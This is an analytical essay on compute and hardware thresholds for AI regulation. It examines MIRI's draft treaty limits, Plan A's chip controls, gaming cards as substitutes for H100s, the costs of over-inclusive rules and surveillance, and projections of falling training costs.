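The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues limits both the memory and the speed of the chips in one place, at the level of 16 H100s. With any card in the table, a site would reach the memory limit well before the speed limit. Gaming and workstation cards have a lot of memory for their speed, because games and film scenes need it. If the draft's definition of an AI chip included graphics cards, it would affect some places that most people wouldn't expect.

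An internet café with 81 gaming PCs, each with an RTX 5080, would exceed the memory limit with the speed of only nine H100s. A design studio would exceed it with 14 artists, each with one RTX PRO 6000. A university laboratory with two servers of eight 80-gigabyte A100s each would have exactly the memory of 16 H100s but the speed of five, and any further card would put it over the limit. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of such a server at under $200,000. A small hosting firm with two eight-H100 servers would be exactly at both limits.

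Desktop computers whose processors share one large pool of memory are the most extreme case. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI work, has 128 gigabytes, so ten have as much memory as 16 H100s. Apple has sold the Mac Studio with as much as 512 gigabytes, and three of those have more. The three Macs can hold very large models that someone else has trained, but they are far slower than 16 H100s.

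### What counts as an AI chip

The number of these owners that a hardware rule covers depends mostly on how it defines an AI chip. A definition based on speed must include a way to measure that speed. Training multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, and a chip can keep the running total in 16 bits or, for greater accuracy, 32 bits. The RTX 5090 does 16-bit multiplication at 419 trillion FLOP/s with a 16-bit total, but half as fast with a 32-bit total. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same silicon but does not slow down with a 32-bit total.

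An RTX 5090 therefore counts as either 0.21 or 0.42 of an H100, so matching sixteen H100s takes either 76 or 38 of them. Its Total Processing Performance is about 3,400 or 6,700 on the same two assumptions. If a rule covered every chip that scores above 4,000, an A100, at about 5,000, and an RTX PRO 6000, at about 8,100, would both be AI chips. Whether the RTX 5090 was one would depend on which of the two assumptions applied.

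The advertised speeds are even more misleading. NVIDIA's largest figure for the RTX 5090, 3,352 trillion operations per second, assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity. It is sixteen times the card's 16-bit speed. A drafter who compared it with the H100's 989 trillion would conclude that one gaming card equals 3.4 H100s and that five cards exceed a limit of sixteen H100s.

A rule could instead cover only chips sold for data centres. That would exempt the café, the studio and nearly every private owner, but anyone trying to get round the rule could buy gaming cards. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gives the RTX 5090's launch price as $1,999. At that price, the 76 cards that match sixteen H100s by speed cost $152,000, against $416,000 for the H100s at their 2025 price. The real saving is smaller. Murtaza found the RTX 5070 selling far above its list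 price in October 2026, and the RTX 5090's price has probably risen too. Gaming cards also exchange data much more slowly than H100s, so they would train a large model at lower utilisation.

A narrower exemption might cover individual gaming cards but not large groups of them. The regulator would then have to distinguish gaming cafés from computing clusters, which is easy during a visit but difficult using sales records.

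### The over-inclusion argument

Critics of low thresholds can argue from base rates. As the cost of crossing a threshold falls, the number of people who can cross it grows from a few hundred to millions. Someone who would train a dangerous model needs harmful or reckless aims as well as skill and suitable data, and such people do not become ten times more common when the price falls tenfold. Each step down therefore adds mostly harmless people, and the regulator spends more for every dangerous run it finds:

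cost per dangerous run found = (runs checked × cost per check) ÷ (dangerous runs × share of them that a check detects)

Suppose that each check costs $10,000, detects 80 per cent of dangerous runs, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose also that lowering the threshold increases the number of runs it covers each year from 200 to 50,000, and the number of dangerous runs among them from one to three. All these numbers are invented.

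| Threshold | Runs a year | Dangerous runs | Cost of all checks | Cost per dangerous run found | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 200 | 1 | $2 million | $2.5 million | 4 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,000 | 2 | $20 million | $12.5 million | 40 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 50,000 | 3 | $500 million | $208 million | 1,000 |

At the lowest threshold, the regulator would accuse about 400 harmless developers for every dangerous one it found. The last step, lowering the threshold from 10^22 to 10^20, adds $480 million in checks and covers one more dangerous run. The checks have a four-in-five chance of finding that run, so each additional find costs an expected $600 million, more than the average cost per find.

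Whether that is too much depends on the harm a dangerous run would do, as well as on the ratio of harmless to dangerous runs. If each dangerous run were certain to cause $1 billion of damage, the smallest amount in California's definition of a catastrophe, even $600 million would be worth paying. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected damage would be $10 million, and only the checks at 10^24 would be worth their cost.

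Smaller runs probably also do less expected damage. Karpathy compares talking to a nanochat model trained with 4 × 10^19 FLOP to talking to a kindergartener, and a language model that weak cannot help anyone much with a weapon. Models for narrow purposes may be dangerous at a smaller size, but even the revoked US order's threshold for biological models was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times higher than 10^20.

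This reasoning is weaker for adapted models, because they keep nearly all the ability of the original. Fine-tuning a downloaded model with 32 billion parameters on 500 million tokens takes just under 10^20 FLOP, so a rule that counts only added computation would need a threshold about that low to cover this work. Even that threshold would miss the s1 reasoning model, which took only about 10^19 FLOP of further training. A threshold low enough to cover s1 would also cover anyone who trained a model on an RTX 5090 for a day and a half.

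### Being able to cross a line

The illustration counts training runs, while warnings about low thresholds are often based on the much larger number of people with a suitable computer. Millions of gamers own a card that could reach 10^20 FLOP, but very few of them will spend weeks training a language model that is worse than one they can download for free. If a rule only requires people to report training runs, it doesn't affect the rest.

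A hardware threshold would also catch owners who train nothing, such as the café with 81 gaming PCs. The number of people able to train a model also matters if the rule is a ban. Someone who means to break a ban will not report the run, so inspectors have to look for it among everyone with enough hardware. At 10^20 FLOP, that means millions of owners rather than the 50,000 runs in the illustration. Cloud companies could help by watching for large customers, but they would see little of the university work, since most academics in the survey rented nothing.

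What the rule requires matters as much as whom it covers. Suppose that reporting a run takes two hours at $50 an hour, or $100. Reporting 50,000 runs a year would then cost $5 million, a hundredth of the cost of inspecting them all at $10,000 each. For a developer at 10^20 FLOP, the report would cost about as much as the run itself, and an inspection would cost 50 to 100 times as much as the run. At 10^24 FLOP, the same inspection would add about 1 per cent or less to the cost of the run.

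Waiting for approval would burden small runs in a similar way. A run of 10^20 FLOP takes nine hours on eight H100s, so even a one-week review would take about 19 times as long as the training. The delay would slow researchers who change their plans after each result more than a company that spends months preparing one large run.

Reports save money only if they help the regulator choose whom to inspect. In the illustration at 10^20 FLOP, if the regulator inspects 2 per cent of the reported runs, the inspections and forms together cost $15 million a year. If it picks those runs at random, it finds a dangerous one about every twenty years, at a cost of about $310 million each, which is more per dangerous run found than inspecting everyone would cost. If the forms help it choose a 2 per cent that contains half of the dangerous runs, the cost falls to $12.5 million for each one found, the same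 as at the 10^22 threshold. That lower figure assumes that dangerous developers file truthful reports, which careless developers might do but malicious ones would not.

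## What are the arguments for and against a very low limit?

The lowest limits under discussion come from people who believe that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone. Anyone who shares that belief can answer the objection that a low limit covers too many harmless training runs, because preventing one run that produces such an AI would justify a very large number of needless checks.

### What the proposals would restrict

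Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out this belief in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. On the book's website, they propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. They offer eight as an example and do not derive it. They also want a ban on research. They note that nine H100s cost at least $270,000, or $30,000 each, which is in the middle of the range that resellers were asking for single cards in July 2026. In a year, eight H100s running at 8 bits and 40 per cent utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model like SmolLM3.

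The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for those above 10^22, and permits at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. They price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The chips alone cost about $416,000 that year, and two complete eight-chip servers cost about $680,000.

The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the agreement. Members' police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored sites, at least until chips could reliably report their own use. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They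 list its drawbacks as lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, losses for industry and some added risk of authoritarian rule.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slower advance instead of a halt. In its "Plan A", the US and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, companies keep training more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise together.

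Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of Plan A, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten. Factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centres that house them would all have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and be able to prove which code they were running. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them. Alexander's example of a customer is Google, but the list has no exemption for people who buy only a few chips, so taken literally it would require a university laboratory to register before buying one H100.

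### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's post explaining the thresholds starts from the fact that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will reduce a model's prediction error, but that error doesn't translate directly into abilities. The prediction also holds only while training methods and data quality stay the same, and both were improving quickly.

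MIRI judged that the best models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Alexander, by July 2026 the US government had temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards.

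Another reason for a low threshold is the delay before an agreement comes into force. MIRI assumed this would take one to two years, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does today.

The main argument for a very low limit is that setting it too low would deprive the world of useful models, while setting it too high, in MIRI's view, may lead to everyone's death. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about chips. They see no point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be, because a limit that is too low would hamper only a few people with interesting projects.

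This argument supports a limit far below today's largest runs much better than it supports 10^24 FLOP in particular. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance to eight. Someone who thought that runs of 10^22 FLOP carried a one-in-a-million risk would want to ban them too. Choosing a particular limit requires some idea of how the risk falls as runs get smaller, and MIRI says nobody has one. It calls its thresholds a gamble and says it is not tied to the exact numbers.

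One reader of the post pointed out that the ban would start at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's, so officials might not take it seriously as policy. The reader thought the existing thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis, and MIRI agreed. Another reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and argued that governments need a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing a limit that low, because nobody could enforce it. If that guess is right, MIRI's thresholds are a hundred to ten thousand times too high, and no realistic chip rule would be strict enough.

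### Checking the 730 days and the hobbyists

MIRI says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that a training run this long would be unprecedented and might expose the developer. The 730-day figure is correct for 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. Other plausible assumptions make the run longer.

| Assumption | Time for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8 bits, 50% utilisation (MIRI's) | 2.0 years |
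| 8 bits, 40% utilisation | 2.5 years |
| 16 bits, 50% utilisation | 4.0 years |
| 16 bits, 40% utilisation | 5.0 years |
| The speed each of DeepSeek's chips sustained while training V3 | 6.0 years |

For H100s, then, two years is close to the minimum, and it is safer to err on the low side when setting a limit. That figure is less safe for newer chips, because the four Blackwell chips that the draft's memory limit allows would need only about sixteen months if they trained at 4 bits.

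MIRI also says that hobbyists and ordinary users will not cross 10^22 FLOP by accident, and the cost and time required support this claim well. A run of that size costs $9,500 to $19,000 in chip rental, or takes nearly four years on an RTX 5090. Karpathy's GPT-2-class model of January 2026 used less than a two-hundredth of that compute. Even fine-tuning the whole of Llama 3.1-405B would take about four billion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP, several times more than most purposes need. A rich enthusiast could still cross the threshold on purpose.

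The claim covers only the training threshold, not the hardware limit that an internet café might exceed.

### Who would need permission

SmolLM3, BLOOM and IBM's Granite 3.0-8B fall inside the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, as does the mathematics training that preceded Weibo's work on VibeThinker. By the rough estimates used earlier, about 360 developers had their largest training run in this band in mid-2025, and perhaps 450 to 900 did by late 2026. The true number is probably higher because Epoch AI's counts miss many small runs.

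These developers would need approval for their training methods, and MIRI expects monitors to work from a list of approved algorithms that existed before the agreement. A company could probably get approval to repeat a known recipe on its own data, but a university group that trains models to compare new methods could not, because using a new method would itself be a violation. The burden would deliberately fall hardest on research, because better methods would let later developers do more below the threshold.

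The ban would affect far more than the leading companies. Olmo 3 32B, from a non-profit institute, used about 10 per cent more training compute than the limit would allow, and the publicly funded Apertus 70B used more than six times the limit. Their developers could keep using these models but could not train successors of the same size.

### Are sixteen chips too few to matter?

Sixteen H100s would need about 1,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, even on MIRI's favourable assumptions. No training run of that size has caused a catastrophe, so a limit of 16 chips looks far too cautious.

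But the chip limit was never an estimate of how many chips are dangerous. Its job is to make an illegal run slow, and the right number follows from the size of the banned run and the delay that the regulator wants:

chips allowed = banned FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of delay)

The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each possible ban threshold in two years, at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. The costs are for a finished cluster at 2025 prices. The power figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, which imply about 1.26 kilowatts per H100 with everything included.

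| Ban on runs above | Unmonitored H100s allowed | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | $830,000 | 20 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | $8.3 million | 200 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | $83 million | 2 megawatts |

Someone who thinks a limit of 16 chips is too strict is therefore objecting to the ban on runs above 10^24. A government willing to ban only runs above 10^26 could leave nearly every university and small company alone and still get its two years.

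The calculation assumes that each owner works alone. Owners might pool small holdings, which is a reason to set the chip limit below what the formula gives, but MIRI's limit has no such margin.

### How far is a gaming card from an AI chip?

Fewer than five RTX 5090 desktop graphics cards match an H100's 16-bit speed, and two RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards do. Defenders of chip rules often reassure the public by comparing AI chips with laptops instead. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, concludes that no cheaper device contains anything like one, and says that matching it would take hundreds of smaller chips. That may be fair for phones and thin laptops, but it is wrong for desktop computers. The H100 also cost well under $40,000 by the time Astral Codex Ten gave that price.

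One of the blog's readers accepted that an H100 is now fairly easy to distinguish from a gaming card, but doubted that this would still be true if ordinary hardware could train something like Anthropic's Mythos model. Another replied that banning specialised chips would still make training about ten times as expensive.

At their launch price, RTX 5090s cost little more than a third as much as H100s with the same raw speed. Gaming cards would be ten times as expensive per useful FLOP only if their utilisation were about 27 times lower, or 1.5 per cent where an H100 achieves 40 per cent. Slow connections between thousands of cards could have that effect on a very large run, but they would do far less harm to a small run on a few cards in one room. Distinguishing AI chips from other chips is therefore most useful for enforcing a limit like 10^26 and least useful for one like 10^22.

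Some market evidence suggests that home graphics cards are a poor substitute for AI accelerators today. A reader of Astral Codex Ten looked into renting out an RTX 4070 for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity. If such cards were useful for serious training, customers should have been bidding for them during the chip shortage.

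Another reader expected that, whatever the definition, chip makers would design a product just below the limit, it would become the cheapest way to train, and regulators would respond with a much broader rule. Export controls have already led Nvidia to design chips for China, and DeepSeek used them to train V3, which is more than three times over the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. It is less certain that regulators would tighten the rule in response, since in January 2026 the US government loosened its limits enough for China to buy the faster H200.

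Readers who favour regulation answered that the law often draws arbitrary lines. US food inspectors object to apple butter with an average of four rodent hairs per 100 grams but accept three. The comparison shows that a legal limit need not follow a natural boundary, but it is little help in judging the risk of evasion because food producers don't profit from adding rodent hair.

### Finding small clusters

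MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. It notes that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, and says it gave this little weight when choosing its thresholds. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two fast home car chargers, so they would not stand out in electricity records. A cluster of 100,000 draws about 126 megawatts.

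The draft relies on many methods at once, including sales records, compulsory reporting, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. These would work best on chips sold after the agreement began, because so few factories make them. Chips already in private hands are harder to trace.

Plan A allows for some chips staying hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and customer records could help trace the rest. The missing 1.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five days if they were in one cluster.

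Under MIRI's reasoning, even a few hundred hidden chips could defeat the limit, because a run just above 10^24 FLOP might produce a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project instead compares the hidden chips with the monitored ones. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, by which time the open projects should have solved the main safety problems. Whether small clusters have to be found therefore depends on whether the danger begins at a fixed level of capability or comes from one country getting ahead.

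Both plans get weaker as methods improve. Alexander says that once a dangerous AI can be trained on academic-grade hardware, the US and China could no longer verify a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even under a ban on new models, researchers would find more efficient algorithms by studying existing models, so they want to restrict research as well.

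One critic of the AI Futures Project argued that Plan A does too little to slow progress in algorithms. The critic expected researchers who could still publish freely to find an algorithm efficient enough for modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another participant replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, in which case limiting chips would slow that progress too. One of the plan's authors answered that it already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support.

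### Is chip control surveillance?

Critics of Plan A called it an Orwellian dystopia and a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds by comparing it to the rules for controlled medicines, such as the sedative Xanax. In the United States, makers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and most people who don't make or sell it never notice the rules. Alexander argues that chips should be easier to control because fewer and larger companies make them.

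Alexander acknowledges that the medicine rules take up a great deal of doctors' and patients' time, cause them a great deal of aggravation, and sometimes lead to serious shortages. For chips, Alexander guesses that prices would rise by a few per cent, which is small beside the nearly 40 per cent rise in one-year H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026. By the essay's overall estimate, Plan A would move the chip industry from around the 50th percentile of US industries for regulatory annoyance to around the 95th. This is also a guess, as Alexander put the new level at the 75th percentile and a chip expert put it at the 95th.

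The analogy works well for factories and for companies that buy thousands of chips. Seven companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and they already deal with many regulators. The analogy fits small owners less well. A pill is used once, but a chip lasts for years and may have several owners, so a register of small holdings would have to follow each chip after its sale, as governments do with cars. The medicine database also records individual patients, so the equivalent for chips would list everyone who owns one.

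Alexander was also not discussing MIRI's draft, so the argument does not support it. To enforce a limit of 16 chips, governments would have to look for small clusters in offices, laboratories and perhaps homes. To enforce the research ban, they would have to question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think it is smaller than the risk on the present course.

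Alexander's second answer is that comparable controls already exist. In January 2026, the essay says, the Trump administration required chip makers to verify the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify the physical security of the sites, and have an outside laboratory test the chips, and hardly anyone objected. But these were conditions for selling certain chips to China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. The rule is a much weaker precedent for registering an American who buys a server than for supervising very large exports.

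Alexander also points out that banks record people's smallest purchases and that OpenAI staff review some alarming chats and debate whether to tell the police. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that existing surveillance is bad and doesn't justify adding more.

The same reader worried less about phones than about a powerful home workstation. The reader had built a computer cheaply from old server parts in 2016 and wanted to be able to do so again as today's expensive hardware gets cheaper. The reader would accept a limit only on machines that need more power than a normal American wall socket can supply, and only if the limit rose with technology. A standard socket supplies about 1.4 kilowatts continuously, enough for one H100 and its share of a server. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is currently far higher than that, but it would not rise with technology, because the draft fixes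 the number while each new chip does more work per watt.

Others dismissed this complaint. One argued that someone who believes superintelligence threatens humanity should not let the objections of a few hobbyists decide the question, since only a tiny fraction of the world's people would lose anything they cared about. That argument is correct if superintelligence is such a threat, but it gives people who doubt the danger no reason to give anything up.

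Montana's lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction by passing a Right to Compute Act, though *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) describes it as vague and without penalties. A state law could not stop the federal government from joining a treaty, but the act shows that lawmakers can treat owning computers as a matter of rights as well as safety.

Plan A's ban on new open-weight models may hurt small developers more than its chip rules. After 2030, the US and China would stop companies from training new models whose weights anyone can download, which Alexander calls a real loss of freedom. Companies would have to publish their research instead, but a start-up that now adapts a free model for a few thousand dollars could not afford to train one from that research.

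### Phones, laptops and a doubling of consumer hardware

Plan A exempts ordinary devices because they are too weak to matter. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably organise that, but could not keep it secret. The largest training run so far on geographically scattered chips reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices. However, the estimate is an average across very different machines, and a gaming desktop contributes far more than a phone.

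The exemption might not last. Plan A suggests two measures in case AI sets off an economic boom and production of consumer hardware heads for about twice its current level. Governments could cap the total and let manufacturers trade permits, which would act like a tax on each device. Or they could require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips to be useless for training AI, and not limit the redesigned chips. Without such a boom, Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s.

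The redesign alarmed readers more than the tax. Several pointed out that graphics and AI both consist mostly of multiplying and adding tables of numbers, so a chip that couldn't run AI could do very little else. One feared locks that let a manufacturer decide what people may do with their own computers, and already avoided Nvidia's cards because the company had restricted cryptocurrency mining on them. Another would rather go back to the hardware of 10 to 20 years ago than accept chips with deliberately disabled functions.

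It is probably impossible to block AI training on gaming cards completely, but partial limits are common. Nvidia already halves the RTX 5090's speed at one kind of multiplication used in training, and games still run well on it. Halving the speed would do little to stop a determined developer. A much larger cut would also slow video editing, scientific software and the AI features that games now use, harming people who bought the cards for those purposes.

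## How does the answer change as computing gets cheaper?

In October 2026 a developer with $1 million could rent enough computing for about 10^24 FLOP. If chips keep improving as they did from 2023 to 2025, the same money will buy about seven times as much in 2031. Training methods are improving too, so each operation will probably contribute more to the finished model. Cheaper chips let more developers reach a compute threshold, but better methods also let developers build more capable models without reaching it.

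### What 10^26 FLOP will cost

The price of a fixed amount of computation falls as a dollar buys more of it:

cost after t years = cost now ÷ (1 + g)^t

If computation per dollar keeps growing at 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $95 million at October 2026 rental prices would cost $13 million in 2031 and $1.8 million in 2036. Small changes in the growth rate compound over ten years.

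| Growth in computation per dollar | Cost in 2031 | Cost in 2036 | Year the cost reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% a year (top of Epoch AI's interval) | $7.5 million | $0.6 million | 2035 |
| 49% a year | $13 million | $1.8 million | 2038 |
| 36% a year (bottom of the interval) | $20 million | $4.4 million | 2041 |
| 32% a year (doubling every 2.5 years) | $24 million | $5.9 million | 2043 |
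| None for two years, then 49% a year | $29 million | $3.9 million | 2040 |

The slower rates are at least as plausible as the 49 per cent rate, because part of the past growth came from shorter number formats, which Epoch AI does not expect to get much shorter.

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.40 in April 2026, the middle of the range that SemiAnalysis recorded for that month. If the rent had followed the 49 per cent trend, it would have fallen to about $1.39. The actual figure was 73 per cent higher than that, which puts the H100 about 16 months behind the trend.

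A customer who can switch to newer chips has done better. In the second half of 2023, an H100 rented for $6.62 an hour on SemiAnalysis's index. In early December 2026, a B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits, rented for the same price. Computation per dollar of rent therefore grew by about a third a year, close to the slower trend of doubling every 2.5 years. At 49 per cent a year, it would have grown 3.6-fold. Even a third a year may overstate the growth, because chips were also scarce in late 2023. The two indexes also use different data, since only the H100 index includes a survey of contract prices.

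### What a long memory shortage would do

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Micron says customers have already committed to most of next year's supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to continue until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies sell memory, so they have some interest in getting customers to order quickly.

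More expensive memory alone would slow the fall in training costs but not stop it. Memory of all kinds makes up about $2 million of the $7.8 million price of a Rubin rack. If memory prices doubled again and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the rack would cost about a quarter more, cancelling seven months of progress at 49 per cent a year. The price of a FLOP would hold steady for longer only if memory prices kept rising or the shortage let chip makers and cloud companies charge more for everything else. The shortage did raise rents in 2026, so the table includes a two-year stall, which roughly doubles the cost of the run in 2031.

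The shortage could also turn into a glut. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports investors' worry that record spending on data centres would end in oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also discusses the risk of overcapacity. A glut would let prices fall back to the old trend, and the stall would then make little difference to a threshold meant to last ten years.

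### How much computation a given capability needs

For several years, the usual estimate was that training methods improved threefold a year. It came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models, relating each one's prediction error to its size, training data and date. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, and that larger training runs had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

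Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined models' scores on many tests to place them on one capability scale, then estimated how much less computation later models needed to reach the same level. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, fitted a line through the models that set a new record for reaching a given capability with the least computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of relying on published models. Ho reviewed most of this work in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a personal best guess that also covers the later phases of training.

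| Estimate | Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, for catching up with an existing model | about 60-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, for pre-training from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho says the guess could easily change. The data are thin because few developers publish their training compute and tests go out of date quickly. Extrapolating from a few models can give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

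The statistical approach has a different weakness. Ho's 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) dropped the assumption and found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. The improvements that all developers shared totaled only 7.5-fold over the period it studied.

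### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone* makes this assumption explicitly because it lacked the data to test it. If the assumption is wrong, a figure measured on the largest models is a poor guide to what a university laboratory or a start-up can do.

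Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of several designs to compare how much computation each needed. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they removed the improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, efficiency fell by about the same amount at every model size they tried.

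They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching to Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, a better balance between model size and data reduces it 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted reduces it 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress reduces compute only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

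This is a long extrapolation. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they estimated the gap between the two designs at budgets about 100,000 times larger than those in their experiments. They also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks explains most of the recent gains. Data can help small models a great deal. In an early case of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, although BERT had to be trained first. *Secret Sauce* likewise finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier.

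The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check at small scale. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and by March 2026 Karpathy's nanochat project could match it for $48. Better chips and methods together therefore cut the cost about 2.6-fold a year. If chips improved by 49 per cent a year, methods improved about 1.7-fold a year, less than any estimate in the table. This is only one model, but it fits the view that small runs have gained more slowly.

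### Both trends together

If a model needs 10^26 FLOP in late 2026, and the computation required then falls threefold a year while computation per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, the price of matching that model falls about 4.5-fold each year.

| Year | FLOP needed to match the 2026 model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | $95 million |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $21 million |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $4.8 million |
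| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.1 million |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $240,000 |
| 2031 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $53,000 |

The total fall in cost is about 1,800-fold. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected a thousandfold fall over five years, or about fourfold a year. It assumed that training methods would double in efficiency every eight to nine months. That gives a factor of 100 to 180 over five years and leaves a factor of about 6 to 10 to come from cheaper hardware. The 49 per cent trend gives 7.3 over the same period, which is within that range, so the hardware part of the projection has held up well, at least for purchase prices.

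Two older cases also agree with it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

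The answer for 2031 is still very uncertain. If methods improve only 2.1-fold a year and computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, matching the 2026 model will cost about $580,000. If methods improve at Ho's tenfold rate and computation per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, it will cost $130. A hobbyist could then match a $95 million model on a gaming card in about five months. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that the tenfold rate would continue for five years at ever smaller scales.

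### What happens to a fixed line

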